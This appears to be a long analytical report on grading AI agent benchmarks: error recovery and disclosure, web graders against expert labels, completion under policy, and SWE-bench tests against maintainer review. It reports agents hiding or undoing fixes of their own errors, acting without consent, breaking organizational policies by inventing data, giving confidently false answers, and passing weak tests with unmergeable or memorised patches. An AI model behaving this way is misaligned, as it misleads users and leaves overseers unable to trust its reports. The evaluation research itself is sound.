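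Most users would be happy with a cancelled order and an apology. *SecondChance* doesn't count this as a correction, because it requires a return to the original state. Sah and colleagues more helpfully distinguish between reversible, compensatable and irreversible effects. Cancelling the share order would compensate for the error without erasing it, much as a refund compensates for a charge.

Some errors become permanent immediately. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 BFCL runs step by step to find out when a fix stopped being possible. In nine runs, the error could not be fixed once the agent had made it. In 14, the agent could still have fixed the error at the end of the run, and the other seven were unclear. Being better at recovery would not have helped the agent in the nine runs, which is a reason to penalize the action itself, as NFTBench does.

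Another option is to grade how well the agent limits the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a benchmark of 50 desktop tasks that begin after the harm has happened. In one, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. It can delete the message, but anyone who has already read the data will still know it.

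BackBench has people watch videos of two agents dealing with the same situation and choose the one that did better, with no pass mark. They judge only the actions each agent completed, and a failed attempt doesn't count against an agent unless it does harm. Li and colleagues used these choices to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a version that wrote ten recovery plans and had a second model, trained on human preferences, select one. They estimate that people would prefer the version with the second model 67% of the time.

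Reviewers can make comparisons like this even when a full repair is impossible, but the comparisons can't establish that either agent did well enough. One reviewer compared two agents that had each sent a message telling people to disregard an earlier one, without saying what to do instead. The reviewer preferred the agent that sent it after 13 seconds to the one that took 19. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent would need to know whether that message was an adequate response, and it can't learn that from the reviewer's preference.

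### Corrections that do not last

An agent can correct an error and later undo the correction. In *SecondChance*, agents given guidance corrected the error at some point in 84 BFCL runs, but undid the correction in 13 of them. In one of those 13, the agent corrected the error again, so 72 runs ended with it fixed. Agents undid corrections less often in τ²-bench (4 of 58 runs) and AppWorld (1 of 26).

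| Guided runs | Corrected at some point | Corrected at the end | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 84 | 72 | 0.14 |
| τ²-bench | 58 | 54 | 0.07 |
| AppWorld | 26 | 25 | 0.04 |

The open-weight models made ten of the 13 reversals in BFCL, and all ten followed actions that the user hadn't asked for. Even when the testers made the correction themselves, agents undid it in 20 of 180 runs, and 17 of those runs ended with the error back in place.

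GTAGym grades the correction within a short window. Grading it at the end of the run instead solves most of this problem, but gives full credit to an agent that undid its correction and then fixed the error again. That seems acceptable for a success rate, but a developer would want to know that the agent undid its correction.

### Should silence after a repair fail a run?

Suppose an agent switches off roaming on the wrong line, gets the right phone working and never mentions the mistake. *SecondChance* counts this run as a failure, even though the final state is correct.

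An agent should tell the customer about a mistake even after repairing it, because the customer may already have received a confusing message about the change or incurred a charge. The agent may also be wrong about what it needs to undo, and a customer who knows about the change can object. Silent repairs also make it harder for a company to learn how often its agents make mistakes. But customers don't want to hear about every typo. *SecondChance* largely avoids the question of which errors are too minor to report, because each of its errors changed stored data and the agent was still responsible for an unresolved problem when the run resumed.

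The disclosure rule hardly affects the results. The team reviewed 279 corrected τ²-bench, retail and airline runs, mostly from follow-up tests, and rejected six. It left another 17 undecided because it wasn't clear whether the agent had told the user. So the agent stayed silent about its error in at most 23 of the 279 runs. Most of the corrections came from GPT-6.1 Sol, which often mentions its errors, or from guided runs, where the instructions tell the agent when to involve the user.

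Silence was much more common among agents that didn't fix anything. Without guidance, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about the error in 74% of its τ²-bench runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. Guidance made many models more talkative without making them much more useful. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, acknowledged the error in 61% of its guided runs and corrected none. (Nobody has checked these acknowledgment figures against human judgments.)

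A stricter rule would require the agent to explain the error and get the user's agreement before correcting it. Dokme and colleagues don't require this to count a recovery as complete, because the correction only restores what the user had before and asking takes an extra turn. They also report results under the stricter rule. The next table covers GPT-6.1 Sol on the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a known fix, at three runs per checkpoint. In the last column, the agent also needs the user's explicit consent to every other change.

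| Help | Complete recoveries (of 54) | With consent to the correction | With consent to every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| Notified | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| Located | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| Guided | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Under the ordinary rule, telling the model where the error is raises its score from 20 to 32. Under the consent rule, the same information lowers its score from 9 to 2, because the model fixes the error without asking. The guided runs lose almost no points under the consent rule, because those runs were told to ask first. A consent requirement that the agent doesn't know about therefore mostly measures whether the agent happened to be told to ask.

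The consent rule rejected 60 of the notified and located runs, but most of them went well. In 57 the customer got what they wanted, and in 50 the agent told them about the error after fixing it. Asking for consent also takes time. In the main study, GPT-6.1 Sol's complete recoveries took a median of 15 model calls with guidance and 11 without it.

Li and colleagues showed people with programming skills 1,130 pairs of recovery plans. The participants rated each plan on eight qualities and chose the one from each pair that they would want the agent to carry out. They preferred plans that were fast and focused. Good communication and respect for the user's choices had no statistically significant effect on their choices.

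People may still care about disclosure. The estimated weight for communication was 0.086 with a standard error of 0.071, which is compatible with no effect or with one nearly as large as that of speed (0.258). Communication mattered more in scenarios about mental health support and access to accounts. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They were also choosing between plans for incidents they had just read about, which is different from finding out later that an agent had changed something in their own account without telling them.

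When an error has changed a user's data or money, it seems reasonable to pass the run only if the agent tells the user about it afterward. This takes one sentence, and the user can still object. Requiring the agent to ask first makes more sense when the repair itself could do harm, for instance by cutting off a phone line that someone is using. The agent's instructions should then say that it has to ask.

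## Web tasks judged by fixed rules, by experts and by policy limits

In many web tasks, the user only wants information, such as which products sold best in January, so there is no stored record for a program to compare. The grader must judge whether the agent's answer matches an expected one, and it can be too strict or too lenient.

### How a fixed rule grades a web task

WebArena, a widely used web benchmark, has 812 tasks on five self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the grader may check the state of the site (such as whether a post appeared), compare the final web address with the expected one, or run a custom script for a more complex condition, such as a price below $50. When a task asks for information, the grader compares the agent's answer with a stored one.

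Some of these comparisons require an exact match, while others only require the answer to contain a certain string. If the stored answer is "21 orders", an exact match rejects "There were 21". The looser rule accepts an answer that lists several guesses if one of them is right. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent that operates computers, counted 176 WebArena tasks with the looser rule and 45 with the exact one. Its team also corrected 71 tasks, including one where the order count should have been 21 instead of 24. Before that correction, an agent would have had to give the wrong count to pass.

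Other grading mistakes are harder to predict from the rule. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a WebArena run in which the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts but was marked as failing. A site can also keep changes from earlier runs, so an agent gets credit for work it didn't do. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found six such successes in its own results, and removing them reversed one of its verdicts.

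### The same runs graded by rules and by experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) tested five benchmarks' own rules and 12 LLM judges against expert labels. The labels cover 1,302 runs by four models on those benchmarks. An expert reviewed every run and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects and whether it repeated itself.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, all long superseded. The table gives their success rates on three of the benchmarks, based only on whether the expert judged the run successful. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and WorkArena++ consists of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow.

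| Model | WebArena, rule | WebArena, expert | VisualWebArena, rule | VisualWebArena, expert | WorkArena++, rule | WorkArena++, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.8% | 55.1% | 23.9% | 28.3% | 8.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% | 17.4% | 35.9% | 4.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% | 17.4% | 21.7% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.4% | 22.4% | – | – | 3.5% | 9.2% |

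The rules gave a lower score than the experts in all eleven comparisons, but the gap varied widely. On WebArena, Qwen led GPT-4o by 4 points under the rules but trailed it by 9 according to the experts. On WorkArena++, Qwen ranked first under the rules, while the experts placed it behind both Claude and GPT-4o. The samples are small. On WebArena, the percentages fit 78 runs for each of the top three models, so a gap of 4 points is only three runs.

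The rules weren't simply stricter than the experts, because they also passed some runs that the experts failed. Two measures separate the two kinds of mistake. *Precision* is the share of the grader's passes that the expert also passed, and *recall* is the share of the expert's passes that the grader also passed. Over all five benchmarks, the rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. So about one in six of their passes was false, and they rejected 44% of the good runs. The two measures also determine how far the score is off:

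measured success rate = expert success rate × recall / precision.

Here recall divided by precision is 0.67, so the rules reported about two-thirds of the success that the experts saw.

### LLM judges on the same runs

None of the 12 LLM judges reached a precision of 70%. GPT-4o came closest, at 69.8%, when it read the accessibility tree, a text version of the page made for screen readers. The published figures imply a recall of about 83%, so this judge counted nearly a fifth more successes than there were.

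Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, later tested their own judge, WebJudge, on these runs. A model first lists the task's requirements, then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and finally uses the requirements, the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer, because agents often claim things that never happened. It therefore can't detect when an agent opens the right page but reports the wrong price.

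The percentages in the two studies correspond to whole numbers of runs, so each grader's mistakes on the 310 WebArena runs can be worked out from them. WebJudge-7B uses a small trained model to pick the screenshots.

| Grader | Runs passed | False passes | False fails | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 119 | – | – | 38% |
| Fixed rule | 81 | 17 | 55 | 26% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 85 | 16 | 50 | 27% |
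| WebJudge-7B | 111 | 25 | 33 | 36% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 135 | 37 | 21 | 44% |
| GPT-4o with accessibility tree | 151 | 45 | 13 | 49% |

The last three judges each made 58 mistakes, so they agreed with the experts equally often (81%), but the success rates based on their verdicts range from 36% to 49%. A judge's agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show whether its scores are too high or too low. WebJudge-7B comes closest to the experts' success rate because its false passes and false fails nearly cancel out. It is a decent choice for estimating an average, but almost a quarter of its passes are false, which makes it a poor choice for selecting successful runs to train on.

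Some of the 58 may be the expert's mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.3% agreement between human annotators on this dataset, so a second expert would have disagreed with the first on about one run in ten.

### Whether later work has changed the picture

A second study supports the finding that WebArena's rules reject good runs. The experts passed 55 of the 229 WebArena runs that the rules failed, or 24%. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 failed runs, 93 of them from AgentRewardBench, using two LLM judges and two groups of people. They concluded that the WebArena grader had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs (22%). Their study tests the labels more than the benchmark, because the two studies share the same pool of runs.

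They also distinguished grading errors from broken tasks. On AssistantBench, where agents look up answers on the open web, they found no grading errors, but 5 of 23 failures came from tasks nobody could have completed, for example because the site required proof that the visitor was human.

The same problem affects newer models. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks from WebArena and had people review every failure. In all four settings, the agent had a tool that kept notes on its progress. In two of them, it also had a written guide to the procedure for most tasks.

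| Setting | Passed by the original grader | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

In the original scores, the agent without the guide passed six fewer tasks when it had ten extra steps. After review, the difference was one task, so most of the apparent harm came from the grader. Some false fails in this study occurred because the agent found a valid result but then ended the run in a way the grader didn't accept.

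The reviewed scores are probably too high, though, because Gan and colleagues checked only failures. In AgentRewardBench, 17 of the 81 WebArena passes were false (21%). If the same share applied here, about 11 of the 51 original passes in the last row would be false, which would nearly offset the 12 passes that the reviewers recovered.

Programs sometimes grade more accurately than LLM judges. *OpenComputer* (2026) had people grade 120 runs on desktop software. A coded check written for each task matched the human verdict on 113 of them, and an LLM judge on 95. The coded check could read the application's stored data, while the judge had to infer it from what was visible on the screen. In AgentRewardBench, the rules also did well on WorkArena, where the grader checks records in ServiceNow, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 92%. But checking records doesn't always work this well, since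 recall on the more complex WorkArena++ tasks was only 38.5%.

Judges have improved since 2025, at least in their developers' own tests. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, which passes at most 8% of the runs that human graders fail. In their tests, WebJudge passes at least 22% of such runs, and the judge that came with WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, passes at least 45%. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it sees the run, because a model that writes criteria while grading tends to tailor them to what the agent did. It then checks every screenshot against every criterion.

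It also grades process and outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. The outcome grade depends on the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" Rosset and colleagues assume that such a user would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested warranty, so a run with an unwanted side effect almost always fails.

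Simpler judges remain in use. For *StructAgent* (2026), a WebJudge-style grader with a newer model agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs (86%), about the same rate as in 2025. It made 14 false fails and 7 false passes, so it understated the success rate by almost 5 points.

### Harder tasks or a stricter grader?

By early 2025, two developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues doubted that web agents were that good, so they built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two people graded each run. OpenAI's Operator, which had scored 87% on WebVoyager, scored 61.3%, and four of the other five agents scored about 30%.

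Human grading does not explain this whole drop, because the tasks changed too. To measure the effect of the tasks, Xue and colleagues wrote a very simple agent that types one query into Google and opens a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, so the harder tasks lowered its success rate by 29 percentage points. The six main agents were also told not to use Google, which ruled out this shortcut.

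The developers of the Browser Use agent reported a success rate close to 90% on WebVoyager, using WebVoyager's own judge. On Online-Mind2Web, human graders passed only 30.0% of the agent's runs. The same judging method (with GPT-4o) agreed with them 71.3% of the time. Even if the other 28.7% had all been false passes, the judge would have reported a success rate of only 58.7%. At least half of the roughly 60-point drop must therefore have come from the tasks and test conditions.

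That judge takes the agent's final answer into account, which is a real weakness because a confident but wrong answer can easily lead it to pass a failed run. In one run, Browser Use was looking for cars near Kentwood, Michigan, and presented cars in Wisconsin and California as if they were nearby.

Scoring the same Online-Mind2Web runs with several graders shows the effect of the grader alone. The last two columns use the same WebJudge method with different models.

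| Agent | People | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

The judge scored all six agents too high when it used GPT-4o and too low when it used o4-mini. Operator ranks first whether people or either model grades the runs, but its lead over Claude 3.7 is 5 points with human grading and 11 or 12 with the models.

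WebJudge also grades part of the process. Under its instructions for Online-Mind2Web, an agent fails if it filters for items under $25 when the user wants items under $50. It also fails if it types all the requirements into the search box when it should have used filters, because the results might not meet them. An agent that picks the wrong filter and then fixes it isn't penalized. These filtering rules are reasonable when the user wants a complete list, but harsh if the user only needs one suitable product.

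Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, changed both the tasks and the grading. They named the website the agent had to use, replaced expired dates and removed trivia questions that a model could answer from memory. Operator scored 68.6% when people graded its runs against written criteria, 18 points below the 87% that OpenAI had reported. There is no way to tell how much of the difference is due to grading. The clearer criteria did make the grading more consistent, since the annotators agreed with each other 95.9% of the time.

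### Completion under policy

People and judges in these studies mostly assessed whether the agent did what the user wanted. An employer may also care whether the agent deleted a record or invented an email address to fill in a form. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) adds policies against such actions to web tasks. The current version has 375 tasks in three business applications, two of them from WebArena, and 3,057 policies. Some policies require the agent to ask before an irreversible step, and others forbid it to open certain pages or make up data. The organization's rules take priority over the user's wishes, so if the rules require new code repositories to be private, the agent should keep one private even when the user asks for it to be public.

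The main measure is *completion under policy*. For a task t,

CuP(t) = C(t) × 1[V(t) = 0],

where C(t) is 1 if the run passes all the task's success checks and 0 otherwise, and V(t) is the number of policy violations. The bracket equals 1 if there were none and 0 if there was at least one. In the table, f is again the share of completions that the stricter rule rejects.

| Agent | Completion | f | Completion under policy |
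|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 0.41 | 20% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 0.42 | 15% |
| WebVoyager's agent | 12.8% | 0.20 | 10.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 0.38 | 15.0% |

All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so their scores are out of date. The scores are also pass@3, which tends to make them higher than single-attempt scores. The testers included the policies with every page they showed the agents, so any violations can't be blamed on missing policies.

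WebVoyager's agent has the lowest f, but Levy and colleagues think this is because it seldom got far enough into a task for the policies to apply, not because it was more careful. A low f is reassuring only in an agent that completes a fair number of tasks.

The result depends on the number of policies, as it did with the rules that AgentPex extracted from customer-service instructions. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one kind of policy to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while plain completion barely changed. If plain completion stayed near its average of 24.3%, f rose from about 0.25 to about 0.71. A company with dozens of policies should therefore expect a larger drop than the average in the table.

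Programs check the policies, which makes the results reproducible but brings back the problem of fixed rules. For example, to decide whether an agent asked for permission, the program measures how closely the agent's message resembles a required text. An agent that asks clearly in its own words could be marked as violating the policy, so f may be somewhat too high. Using an LLM judge instead could easily make this worse. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy compliance in agents that use tools, a judge found violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%.

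### Different repairs for false fails and false passes

A false fail usually means the grader accepts too few correct results and should accept more, for instance by treating "$6" and "6.00 dollars" as the same amount. A false pass means the grader checks too little and needs another check, such as whether the site changed or whether the agent also bought something else. Loosening a text match reduces false fails but tends to add false passes.

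*WebArena Verified*, a revision of the benchmark, attempts both repairs. It audited all 812 tasks and replaced substring matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, so that a date is compared as a date. For tasks that change something, the grader now checks the site's stored data. Agents also have to answer in a fixed format. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for the release, an agent must state what kind of operation it performed and, if it couldn't finish, choose an error code such as "not found" or "permission denied". Under the old rules, an agent could pass an impossible task by answering "N/A", without understanding why the task was impossible.

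The revision reduced false fails by about 11% on the one agent the team evaluated. Re-scoring older runs is harder than for τ²-bench, because most will lack the new answer format. They may also lack the record of network traffic that the graders use, according to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. A new score on this version therefore reflects changes in both what the agent has to do and how it is graded.

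An evaluator who can't replace the grader can still correct the success rate by having people review a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures:

corrected rate = (measured rate × share of passes confirmed) + (1 − measured rate) × share of failures overturned.

For the WebArena runs in AgentRewardBench, this is 26.1% × 64/81 + 73.9% × 55/229 = 38.4%, the experts' success rate. Both samples are necessary. Developers have much more reason to look for false fails in their own agent's results than for false passes.

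## Code changes that pass the tests but would not be accepted

Tests cover only what their writers thought to check, even though running them automatically makes code look easier to grade than a web task. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether they can read the code and maintain it for years.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a change

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code from just before the fix, along with the text of the issue, which is the public report of the problem (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). It has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the files. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour.

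The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed on the old code and should still pass, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

Grading a code change only by running tests is a pure form of final-state grading. An agent can repeatedly break the program, delete a file and restore it, or try wrong theories about the bug without affecting its grade, as long as the final files pass. Anything in the final files that the tests don't check, such as two hundred lines of duplicated code, doesn't affect the grade either.

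The tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem, and the grader runs only the test files that this change modified. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full set of tests on passing patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% failed. They also generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the human fix and checked a sample of those by hand. They estimate that these weaknesses in the testing had together raised the tools' success rates by about 6 percentage points.

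### METR's pilot

METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, has twice compared test results with code review. The first comparison, *Research Update* (August 2025), was a small pilot. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large software projects that had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and judged that the projects could not have merged any of them into their code as written.

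None of the 15 changes was good enough to merge, but 11 of them had also failed the tests. The other four passed the tests and then failed the review. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not do what the task asked. Even if half of all test-passing changes were good enough to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16.

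METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to make a test-passing change mergeable, roughly a third of the time the whole task originally took. These estimates were rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

### Maintainers review 296 changes

For its second study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of SWE-bench projects, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The AI changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since superseded.

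The maintainers were not told who had written each change, though they may have recognized some of the human ones, which their projects had merged years earlier. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they had no automatic checks and were to overlook missing tests, a problem all four test-passing changes in the pilot had shared. METR counted any change that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

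Reviewers are inconsistent: maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%, which means they accept its changes half as often as the merged human ones.

This adjustment is sensible but rough, because it is exact only if reviewers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad change. If they accept some bad changes, the adjusted score is too high. The 68% is also based on only 47 changes, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the example model's adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty.

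On average, the models' test-based scores were 24.2 points above their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points above the unadjusted ones. The averages themselves follow from these two gaps. If T is the test-based rate and M the unadjusted acceptance rate, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2,

which gives an M of about 23% and a T of about 58%.

METR also tried a looser rule that passes a change if the maintainer thinks it is at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The table shows the implied averages, where f is again the share of test-based successes that the stricter rule rejects.

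| Rule | Unadjusted rate | f | Adjusted rate | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the hidden tests | 58% | – | 58% | – |
| Also at least 80% of the way | 34% | 0.41 | 40% | 0.31 |
| Also accepted by a maintainer | 23% | 0.61 | 33% | 0.42 |

On these figures, the looser rule closes about a third of the unadjusted gap, so a fair number of the rejected changes were nearly good enough. METR, however, describes the results under the looser rule as very similar.

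The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's large gap could be due to a strict reviewer rather than the project's standards. The choice of standard also affects other measures calculated from these scores. For example, METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length of task it completes half the time, falls from about 50 minutes to 8 when code must be acceptable to reviewers instead of only passing the tests.

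### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected changes mainly for not properly fixing the problem, breaking other code, or being poorly written, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR left a few rejections uncategorized.

Whether a rejected change counts as a grading error depends on why it was rejected. If the change does not fix the bug or breaks something else, the tests passed it by mistake, and better tests could catch it. If the code works but is hard to maintain, the test result is correct, and it counts as a false pass only if the success rate is meant to measure mergeable work. A company that needs a throwaway script might reasonably not care about maintainability.

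The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Opus 4 mostly improved on changes that would previously have failed the tests and now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

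The evidence on trends is weak. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test-based scores (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and on scikit-learn it reverses. The Entropic Thoughts newsletter *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026) went further and concluded that there was apparently no trend in mergeable code during 2025. Data from five models are compatible with both no trend and steady improvement.

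### Should a change accepted after comments count?

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one submission and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Many of the 47 human changes had presumably been revised this way before their projects merged them, so METR was comparing the agents' first drafts with finished human work. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

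This is a good reply, and it raises the question of whether a run should count as a success if the agent needed review comments. Suppose a maintainer asks for a shorter function and a different name, the agent makes both changes, and the maintainer accepts the result. Most people would call that a success. Projects have unwritten conventions, and a new human contributor would need the same comments.

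The case against crediting the agent for a change it repairs after review is that the reviewer has done some of the work. A comment such as "this crashes when the list is empty" gives the agent a diagnosis, which is often the hard part. In the desktop tests by Hu and colleagues, hints about where an error was roughly doubled the completion rates of three strong models. A change repaired after such a comment therefore does not count as a self-corrected error.

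METR did not run a second round, but its averages indicate how much one could raise the acceptance rate. The adjusted rate would stay at 33% if none of the rejected changes that had passed the tests became acceptable after comments, and would reach 58% if all of them did. It could go higher if comments also led to acceptable versions of changes that had failed the tests.

*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did measure success over several turns, though with a simulated user in place of a maintainer. Eleven agents attempted 72 tasks. After each turn the framework ran the tests, and if any still failed, the simulated user sent another message. The table gives the share of tasks solved within a given number of turns for the four agents with the best overall scores.

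| Agent | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |

Of the four models, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first with one turn and last with eight, while GPT-6-Astra does the reverse. The differences after eight turns are small, with GPT-6-Astra leading Claude Opus 5 by one task. The gain from the first turn to the second is much larger, at 15 to 32 points.

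That rise probably overstates what review comments would achieve. The simulated user often opens with a vague complaint or a wrong guess about the cause, so later messages supply information that a good bug report would have contained. In 22 of the tasks, the user also raises a second problem once the agent fixes the first. Success still means passing tests, so the study doesn't measure whether feedback improves code quality.

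The last column is a compromise between counting and ignoring later successes. A task that the agent solves earns

score = (K + 1 − k) / K,

where K is the number of turns allowed (five for most tasks, eight for those with two problems) and k is the number used. An unsolved task earns 0. With K = 5, success on the first turn is worth 1, on the second 0.8 and on the fifth 0.2. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half, so an agent that asks a question and then solves the task earns 0.9. This is much kinder to questions than the Berkeley leaderboard, where an agent that stops to ask can fail.

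The discount is arbitrary, however, because a second turn reduces the credit by a fifth whether the user had to explain a subtle bug or merely repeat the request. It seems better to report two success rates, one for first submissions and one after a single round of comments, and the time the reviewer spent. A buyer can then decide how much the reviewer's time matters. If a report can give only one number, the first-submission rate is easier to compare across agents because it doesn't depend on how helpful the reviewer was.

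Acceptance by a maintainer isn't a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. Maintainers can judge readability by reading the code, but they have to measure its speed, so an evaluator who adds code review should keep the tests too.

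### Tests that are too strict

Tests that are too weak accept wrong changes, and these false passes raise the success rate. METR's maintainers found some of these false passes. Tests can also be too strict and reject correct changes, which lowers the rate through false fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

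One flawed task is to make a tool read Python type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution fails if it uses a different name. In another task, the original change fixed three separate problems, and the tests check all three, but the task description includes only one.

A model can still pass an overly strict test if it has seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. On one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not clearly ask for, and correctly identified the later version of Django that introduced it. Overly strict tests therefore favour models that have memorised the original fix.

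OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. A few months later, in July 2026, it audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

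The audit describes four main defects:

- Some tests require implementation details that the task doesn't specify.
- Some task descriptions leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- Some tests cover too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes.
- Some descriptions are misleading or contradict the tests.

Only the third makes a task too easy, while the others mostly cause false fails. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but nobody could have scored above about 70% if all the broken tasks had been impossible. Models must therefore have passed some of them, either because the tests were weak or because the models guessed or remembered the missing details. For this reason, it would be wrong to conclude that the true scores were up to 30 points higher.

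### How far each kind of error moves the score

Two studies re-graded patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified to correct opposite errors. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models look for tests that demand more than the issue specifies, and the models flagged 23% of the tasks. One of the models then loosened those tests, and the researchers re-graded patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote extra tests to catch wrong patches that had passed.

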